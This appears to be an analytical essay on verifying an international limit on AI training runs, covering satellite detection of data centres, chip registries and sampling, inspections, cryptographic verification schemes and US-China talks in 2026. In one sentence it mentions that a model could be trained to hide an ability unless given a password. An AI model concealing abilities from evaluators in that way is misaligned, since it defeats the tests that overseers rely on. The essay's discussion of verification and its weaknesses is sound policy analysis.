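Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a government secretly installs 10,000 of them and achieves 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take

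10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. The chips alone would draw 7 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network roughly double the load, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, so the site would need about 14 megawatts.

A treaty might set a higher or lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposals whose ceilings for a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest is in a draft treaty from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The limit largely determines how visible a violation would be:

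| Limit on one training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 290 days | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 140 MW | A large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.14 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

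The hidden site's load of 14 megawatts is small for an industrial site. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports an estimate that Amazon's AI campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the first to reach one gigawatt, about 70 times the load of the hidden site. A gigawatt would supply around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which describes a public database of large AI sites.

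Newer chips would make the hidden site smaller. At one campus that Epoch AI tracks, the last planned building, due in July 2028, would add the equivalent of 401,000 H100s and use 79 megawatts. With such chips, a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need about 2 megawatts. Most leading training runs probably also use 8-bit arithmetic now, which an H100 performs twice as fast, so the run could take 145 days instead of 290. Huawei's chips are less efficient. At the company's site in Inner Mongolia, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 21 megawatts, so a hidden Chinese site that depended on Huawei's chips would be easier to notice.

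### Satellite pictures of buildings and cooling

Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most of them have cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts distinguish them from warehouses by this equipment, by rows of backup generators and by an electrical substation nearby. The analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate the power available to the computers:

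computing power in watts = capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI thinks an estimate of computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The error can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

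Repeated pictures can also show when a site starts work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, follows the site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. Analysts concluded that its first building was running in June 2025, since construction had finished and some fans showed the coloured smears that moving blades leave in satellite pictures. By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power.

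Pictures are a useful check on what builders announce. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that a satellite picture taken less than three weeks earlier contained unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones.

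In both places, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look like other industrial sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may not be hidden, since the project uses commercial pictures and concentrates on big sites. A government with its own satellites and more analysts should do better.

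Some data centres are hard to recognise even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. A government that wanted to hide a site could put it in an old factory or a mine.

### Heat and electricity

Infrared cameras might reveal a data centre whose cooling equipment is out of sight. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take infrared pictures at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats using such pictures to study data centres as a subject for future research.

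A government could try to lose the heat in water. Teague and colleagues calculated what this would take for a 200-megawatt cluster on the seabed. They assumed that the warmed water would mix through a layer 10 metres deep and 100 metres wide, and that a rise of 0.3°C would be lost among natural changes in temperature. Each cubic metre of seawater absorbs about 4 million joules for every degree it warms, so the current would have to move at

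(200 × 10⁶) / (4 × 10⁶ × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Most coastal currents are faster than that. An observer would have a better chance during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite.

Repairs would be another problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters need a technician on site. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheater would be more likely to build underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

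Electricity records could help find such a building. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But an outside government would normally need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Wasil and colleagues point out that a cheat could also put the data centre inside a power plant.

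### Chip production and shipment records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. Better methods of distributed training will let many small data centres work together on one model, so a country that cheats may not need a single large site. Chip production also depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

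If analysts know roughly how many chips exist, they can subtract those they have traced and get an upper limit on the number that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a useful limit on the size of a secret cluster, but it is still a hundred times the 10,000 chips in the example.

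Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cites a press investigation which found that, before an inspection, smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, presumably to pass off other machines as the missing ones. The serial numbers of missiles under START I were open to a similar fraud.

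Customs and financial records have similar gaps, because a buyer can use shell companies, older chips or chips made at home. American officials can probably get more of these records than Chinese officials can, because many of the key suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it. But American officials know less about the chips that Chinese companies make for themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a public database that combines customs and domestic production data, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total compute an unanswered question.

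### Open sources and secret intelligence

Much of what the public knows about American data centres comes from paperwork. An air-quality permit, for example, usually gives the number and size of the backup generators. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests also watching job advertisements, water use and requests for grid connections. A government can keep a secret site out of these sources, probably more easily in China than in the United States. But a local government in Inner Mongolia publicly reported the completion of one building at Huawei's site.

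National intelligence, which includes recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computers, can go further than satellite pictures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts it as one of six layers of verification, each of which might be able to verify compliance by itself, and treats satellite pictures only as a supplement. A government may be able to gather this intelligence without the other side's consent, but it is unclear how well this would work, and other countries would find the results hard to check.

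How well informants work depends largely on how many people know the secret. If 1,000 people knew about a hidden site and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 100 people, it would be about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others', but fear of the same security service could keep everyone quiet.

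Splitting the chips among many small sites would make each site harder to see but could involve more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of small sites, all of which technicians would have to visit, and argues that nobody could be sure of keeping every site secret.

### The chance of finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that observers could find most sites equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a government tried to hide sites, observers could not rule out secret ones equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. The 10,000-H100 threshold rests mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed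 all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program, but a government could also conceal a site better than any in the sample.

The threshold depends more on power and cooling than on the number of chips. If the program's limit stays near 10 megawatts, a site built with the chips that Epoch AI expects in 2028 could hold the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s before it became easy to recognise. It could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in about two months, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

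The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated with 80 per cent confidence that under a deal to slow AI development, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is quoted in a comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

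If the same shares applied to today's 20.2 million chips, China could hide roughly 20,000 to 280,000. If these were all H100s, they could complete the run in ten days to five months. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The deal also includes auditors and inspectors, so outside observation alone would presumably find fewer chips. The group says the estimate is substantially uncertain and that its members had different intuitions.

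Observers would have much less time than the ten years or more that Milburn and Watman allowed for a major weapon. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, long enough for observers to have a chance of detecting the construction by satellite, but the forbidden run could then finish within a few months. Governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. War on the Rocks compares that decision with the political judgement behind the number of inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks.

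### What a visible data centre is doing

A government that wanted to exceed a limit on training runs might not need a hidden site. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A satellite picture would look much the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering questions from customers. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a data centre, because rental agreements tend to be secret. A rival would need access to the site or its records to find out what the chips were computing.

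Outside observers also cannot see a model being copied. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A country could therefore comply with a limit on training and still obtain a powerful model by stealing one. It would need chips to run the model, but could use those in a data centre it had already declared.

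Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as one of the trends that will force governments to lower any limit over time, but do not estimate its speed. If the compute needed halved every year, which is only an assumption, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,250 after three years. With the chips expected in 2028, the equivalent of 1,250 H100s would need only about a quarter of a megawatt. Lowering the treaty's limit to match would forbid the run but would not help anyone find it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on some research could slow the trend, but a new algorithm is even harder to observe from outside than a small data centre.

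### A non-interference clause for AI

Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected satellites from interference and banned deliberate concealment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments like those in START could protect remote sensing of AI sites in the same way. This would be fairly simple for satellites, because the United States and China could promise not to blind or jam each other's satellites, whatever the satellites were photographing.

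A ban on concealment would be harder to write. The ABM Treaty exempted existing construction practices, and a similar exemption for AI would cover Amazon's buildings without visible fans and any chillers that companies already keep indoors. Without that exemption, companies might have to redesign ordinary data centres. The ban would also require each government to leave valuable targets in plain view. The superpowers accepted this for missile silos, but silos were built to withstand an attack.

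Breaking into a rival's computers is also a national means of finding out what it is doing, and could reveal things satellites cannot, such as what a data centre is computing. But unlike a satellite, which can only observe, an intruder who can read the records of a training run may also be able to copy the model or damage it. The victim would have trouble telling what the intruder intended.

Monitoring and theft can be the same act. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The White House has accused China of industrial-scale espionage against American AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage,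 Report Says* describes a 2025 report that concluded neither data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to stop another state from stealing a model's weights.

The ABM Treaty left "national technical means" undefined, which suited both superpowers. The same vagueness in an AI agreement would let a government claim that the agreement protected its hackers and that fixing a security flaw counted as interference. A rule like SALT II's restriction on encrypted telemetry would be worse, since companies would have to leave some of their data readable to foreign spies. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, list protecting model weights from theft among the preparations governments should start early.

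A workable clause would probably have to name the monitoring methods it protected, such as satellites and other sensors outside the rival's territory, and exclude computer intrusion. The parties could separately promise not to damage or alter each other's AI systems. Both would almost certainly keep hacking, and neither could easily show the other that it was doing so only to observe.

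## Declarations, chip counts and inspections between rival AI powers

Satellites can show that a rival has a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. START I dealt with a similar problem by requiring each side to hand over information that the other could check. Its inventory, serial numbers, inspectors and flight-test data all have rough equivalents for AI. Most proposals apply them to chips, which are physical objects, rather than to easily copied data and algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because AI developers cannot do without it.

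### A list of data centres and chips

Each government would declare its data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and their owners. It would update the list regularly and report any transfers between updates. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Governments could start from public estimates, which already trace most AI chips to their owners.

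Rival AI powers would first have to agree on which chips to count. A list of only the newest AI chips would be short, but older chips can also train models, and the most powerful gaming cards are nearly as capable as some AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest starting with the most advanced chips and widening the list later. Scher and Thiergart warn that exempting small sites would leave a gap, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

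The simplest way to cheat would be to leave chips off the declaration. As with START I, the initial count would be the hardest to check. Hidden chips would lose value faster than hidden missiles because newer chips would overtake them, although better algorithms would let the old chips do more.

A government could also declare working chips and later falsely report them as broken, which would be believable because AI chips fail often. Inspectors would therefore need to see the broken chips, much as they watched crews destroy missiles under START I.

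### Serial numbers for chips

Chips of the same type look nearly identical, so an inspector who finds the right number of chips in a building cannot be sure they are the declared ones. A cheap solution is to glue glitter to each chip's housing and photograph it. The flakes form a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and an inspector can compare the pattern with the photograph on a later visit.

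Inspectors could check a digital identifier without a visit. Nvidia's H100 already contains a private key, a secret number with which the chip can sign messages. An inspector abroad could send the chip a fresh random number and check the signature on the reply. The reply time also puts an upper limit on the chip's distance. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the inspector repeated the test every few seconds, the owner would have little time to disconnect a chip and tamper with it.

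This works only if the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer at the declared site, and that computer would respond to location checks in the chip's place while the chip was used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with checking locations remotely. Manufacturers could build better protection into new chips, but Harack and colleagues expect such chips to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

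A rival would also have trouble trusting the new chips, which are harder to inspect than the missiles that inspectors could measure under START I. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors could destroy a few samples to examine them, but there is no known way to prove that the remaining chips are identical.

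*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler test for chips sold abroad, asking the buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. It describes this method as new, while video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera are better established. A buyer who had resold the chips could not easily return them, but one who was using them for forbidden work could.

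### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. Suppose that a government declares 100,000 chips and that 1 per cent of them are missing or have been swapped for something else. If inspectors choose 300 at random from the list, the chance of finding at least one such case is

P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same 300 checks would work about as well for a million chips, because the result depends on the proportion missing and hardly on the total. But 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. A treaty would probably have to base the sample size on how many missing chips would matter. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips among the 20.2 million in the world, inspectors would need to check about 6,000.

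Small diversions are harder to find. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one. Finding a missing chip would not prove cheating. If 1 per cent of the chips were normally away for repair, inspectors would expect about three to be missing from a sample of 300, and they would need repair records to check why.

As with START I's missiles, inspectors would have to choose chips at random from the whole list, not from a single building. The owner must not have time to move chips after learning which ones the inspectors chose. Even then, sampling the list cannot reveal a chip that was never on it, or show what a chip that is present has been doing.

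### Inspectors in the data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also describes a four-level scale for auditing AI developers. The highest level adds destructive tests of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, which the scale's designers consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

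If checking one chip took five minutes, checking 100,000 would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years for one person working full time. Checking 300 would take 25 hours. Harack and colleagues would have inspectors do one complete check at the start. After that, inspectors would visit at random, when the rival had raised a doubt about a site, and when the owner replaced hardware.

Hardware replacements could keep inspectors busy if a cluster broke down as often as Meta's did while training Llama 3. Each repair is a chance to alter the machines, so a large data centre might need resident inspectors, like the Americans at Votkinsk. These inspectors could watch the doors, record spare parts coming in and dead chips going out, and use cameras to monitor the rest of the site.

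The American inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile stage. Inspecting a data centre would be harder in one way, because a transmitter that fits in a pocket could carry data out. The bigger limitation is that the inspectors would be checking only the machines, so an owner could keep every declared chip in its proper place and still use them all for a forbidden training run.

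### Records of what the chips did

War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce logs of how their chips had been used. These logs would be the closest equivalent to telemetry. Under START I, a government could compare the tapes it received with the signals it had intercepted during a missile's test flight. But nobody outside a data centre can normally intercept the traffic between its chips, so the two sides could not check the logs independently unless they installed a way to do so.

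Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner declares what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of this as they can, and the owner then shows that the remaining unexplained chip time is too little for a violation. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would need only about 8 per cent of them, and the owner would have to account convincingly for more than 92 per cent.

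A cheat could create the missing time by claiming that its permitted work ran more slowly than it did. If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and the owner claimed 35 per cent, one-eighth of the chip time would be free, which is more than the forbidden run needs. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how fast each kind of work should run on each kind of machine. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

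Power meters could show how hard the chips were working in total, but they are poor at showing what the work was. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably distinguish training from other work if the owner tried to disguise it. Someone has to repeat some of the work to check the log itself. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for this at declared sites, along with continuous on-site checks.

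### The Oxford Martin scheme

Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to work even if many small data centres can train a model together, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty has to cover chips used by armies and intelligence agencies. The scheme depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters, such as a 256-bit number, that is calculated from a file but does not reveal the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string.

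The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers from both sides inspect the owner's data centre and agree on what hardware it contains. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering.
2. The owner routes the data centre's traffic through simple devices that both sides have examined.
3. As the chips work, the devices calculate commitments to the data passing through and send them to the rival. The owner keeps the data.
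4. Later, the rival picks some of the commitments at random.
5. The owner sends the matching data, encrypted, to a second data centre, which both sides have inspected and neither controls alone. Computers there recalculate the commitments, so the owner cannot substitute a cleaner version.
6. The computers repeat that part of the work or test whether it followed the rules. Both governments learn the result, and the second data centre deletes the data.

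The owner has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the rival will choose, just as the host of a New START inspection had to declare the warheads on every missile before the inspectors picked one. The same sampling formula applies, with records in place of chips.

The commitments could be produced by the chips themselves or by the devices placed in the network. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a feature called confidential computing, which encrypts the work so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it unnoticed. These chips can also prove what code they are running. Putting the devices in the network would also cover older chips that lack this feature. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat two separate systems.

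By one estimate, engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months. A crash programme might cover a small number of important data centres in about a year. A stronger system covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense effort. These periods run from the start of a serious programme. Governments would have to pay for it and let foreign engineers into their data centres.

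The largest running cost might be computing. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the scheme relies on samples. To repeat 1 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips, the second data centre would need about 1,000 similar chips working all the time. Encryption would also slow the owner's work somewhat, and the owner would have to wait for inspectors during repairs.

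Repeating the work exactly is difficult. Two runs of the same program on AI chips can give slightly different numbers, so the checkers have to allow small discrepancies. A cheat could hide information in those discrepancies, for example in the last digits of a long decimal. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition should be possible with effort.

Delay is a bigger weakness. The owner may want to wait before sending sensitive records, but a site as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia could finish a forbidden run in less than three weeks. If the records arrived a month later, the rival would learn of the violation only after the model existed. One remedy is to encrypt a new model with a key from each government, so that the owner could not use it until the check was complete. But the rival could then hold up a valuable, legal model by prolonging the check.

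The verification scheme depends on the second data centre, and nobody knows yet whether the two sides could build one that both would trust. Harack and colleagues say that building could start immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. The centre would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies because it would hold samples of both countries' most sensitive work. Cutting it off from outside networks would protect the data but make it harder for each government to confirm remotely that the other had not interfered.

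### Six layers or more access

Baker and colleagues would rely on six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent. They based these layers on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it exempts smaller users.

| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep records of the code, models and data used | The rival may not trust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
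| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Show whether the declared work explains all the chip activity | Needs a separate trusted cluster to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
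| Interviews | Expose inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Look for violations at declared and secret sites | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, a violation would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time. The layers are probably not fully independent. The network taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. A government that gave a secret project to a small, loyal group would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of its rival's intelligence work at once.

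The layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are less confident in the human layers. They think whistleblower schemes could work for fairly open research but not for armies or secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. It seems safer to assume they are right when planning a treaty between the United States and China, though even a small risk of exposure would force a cheating state to keep its project small.

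Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, but that governments could often use physical access instead in the meantime. Inspectors who can enter a building and count the chips do not need chips that report their own location, and cameras can then confirm that the chips stay there.

Their most practical idea may be to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many chips means exchanging huge amounts of data, while answering a customer's question requires sending only a little text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, one full set of adjustments to the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. Sending it over an illustrative link of 10 megabytes a second would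 take more than 22 hours, though the same link could carry about two million words of text a second.

Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code. According to Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart's analysis shows that such arrangements could make forbidden training about a hundred times as expensive. But training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit, and Scher and Thiergart expect those methods to improve. The limit also would not stop the owner of an existing powerful model from using it for forbidden research while the cables carried only text.

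Scher and Thiergart also favour secure processors that sit beside existing chips and check what is in their memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think several months might be enough for the simplest devices, but those devices are different and both figures are rough guesses. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more access so that verification needs less technology. This is sensible for counting chips, but much less attractive when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing.

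### What inspectors could learn

An inspector who walks through a data centre sees racks, cables and cooling pipes. Harack and colleagues think this would reveal almost nothing secret, and that transparency would compromise security less than it did at the missile bases opened under the INF Treaty. That is probably true of a commercial site but not of a data centre on a military base, so they advise governments to keep AI chips away from weapons and other sensitive equipment.

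Checking the training work itself exposes far more of a developer's secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on certain new training methods. Developers would have to give inspectors all the code they used for training on monitored chips and let them review the training data. Inspectors would see the algorithms that a company most wanted to protect. A complete set of code, data and settings is enough to reproduce the model without copying its weights. Inspectors might still miss a developer that worked out the forbidden method on a small secret cluster and used the monitored one only for the final training run.

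The main way to check a rival's AI model without exposing either side's secrets is to automate the inspection. With confidential computing, each side can review the program that will run the check, while the owner's model and the rival's test questions stay hidden. Both then see only the result. Each side still has reason to worry, because the rival's test could be a disguised attempt to extract secrets, and the owner could train its model to conceal an ability unless it receives a password.

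The hardware is another weak point, because Nvidia does not intend the confidential computing on the H100's generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In a company's data centre, the feature mainly has to protect customers from remote intruders, but under a treaty the attacker could be a government that owned the building and could take the machines apart. Inspectors and cameras would have to guard against such tampering, so the scheme would still need a good deal of the inspection it was meant to reduce.

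A monitoring device supplied by a rival, such as a network tap, could also be used to spy. The two sides could build the tap with older, simpler chips that both can examine, but these may be too slow for the traffic in a modern data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest installing separate devices from each side, and perhaps a third from another country, with an alarm if their commitments disagree. A power meter that takes a thousand readings a second from a chip may also let a rival work out the data the chip is processing, but measuring only the whole site's total does not carry the same risk.

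Sometimes a person would have to inspect the disputed files. Harack and colleagues imagine an assessor who examines them in the shared data centre and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant", possibly by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance. Because a person's memory can't be erased like a computer's, in an extreme case the assessor might have to live in isolation for years, which they admit would be unworkable in most situations. The need for such a precaution shows how much secrecy a government would give up by admitting an ordinary inspector, who would leave remembering what was in the files.

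Military chips are the hardest case, because even their location may be secret. One proposal, which Harack and colleagues call highly speculative, is to put the chips in a shipping container, let both sides inspect and seal it, and then let the army move it anywhere. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it, over a network that hid its location. But a rival could cause a small tremor or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's position from when its sensors recorded it. The army would also have to leave broken chips unrepaired or bring the container back for another inspection.

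### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on ways to show that a machine's memory has been wiped. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

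Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the test more informative than a demonstration by the builder. Neither project comes close to treaty conditions, under which a state would control the whole building and have months to prepare.

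American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear monitoring methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite as an example of rivals cooperating on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the United States and China could develop methods that both would trust. Working together would let each side check the equipment for hidden functions before it entered a data centre.

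*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting sooner by using American export controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. The tests would provide practical experience, but only of Americans checking other people's chips. If Chinese officials first encountered the equipment as a way to enforce controls against their own country, they would have good reason to distrust it later.

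## Whether two AI powers would need a third party

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed on any limits, so neither had anything to verify yet.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The talks grew out of Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts them among the summit's most important results, but warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could easily upset them. Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

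Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely, except that the American one says "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Even so, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

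Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the United States and China would share methods of testing AI models and set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The offices that exchanged START I notifications had much more specific rules, including a one-hour deadline for acknowledging each message.

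Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described an understanding on military AI in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

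*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Verifying it would be very hard, because no satellite can show whether an officer considered a strike before approving it or simply approved whatever the computer recommended. A November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control had the same weakness. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that agreement with official talks about other military uses of AI.

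The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced any results. The two leaders expect to meet in Miami in mid-December. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### A joint paper on verification

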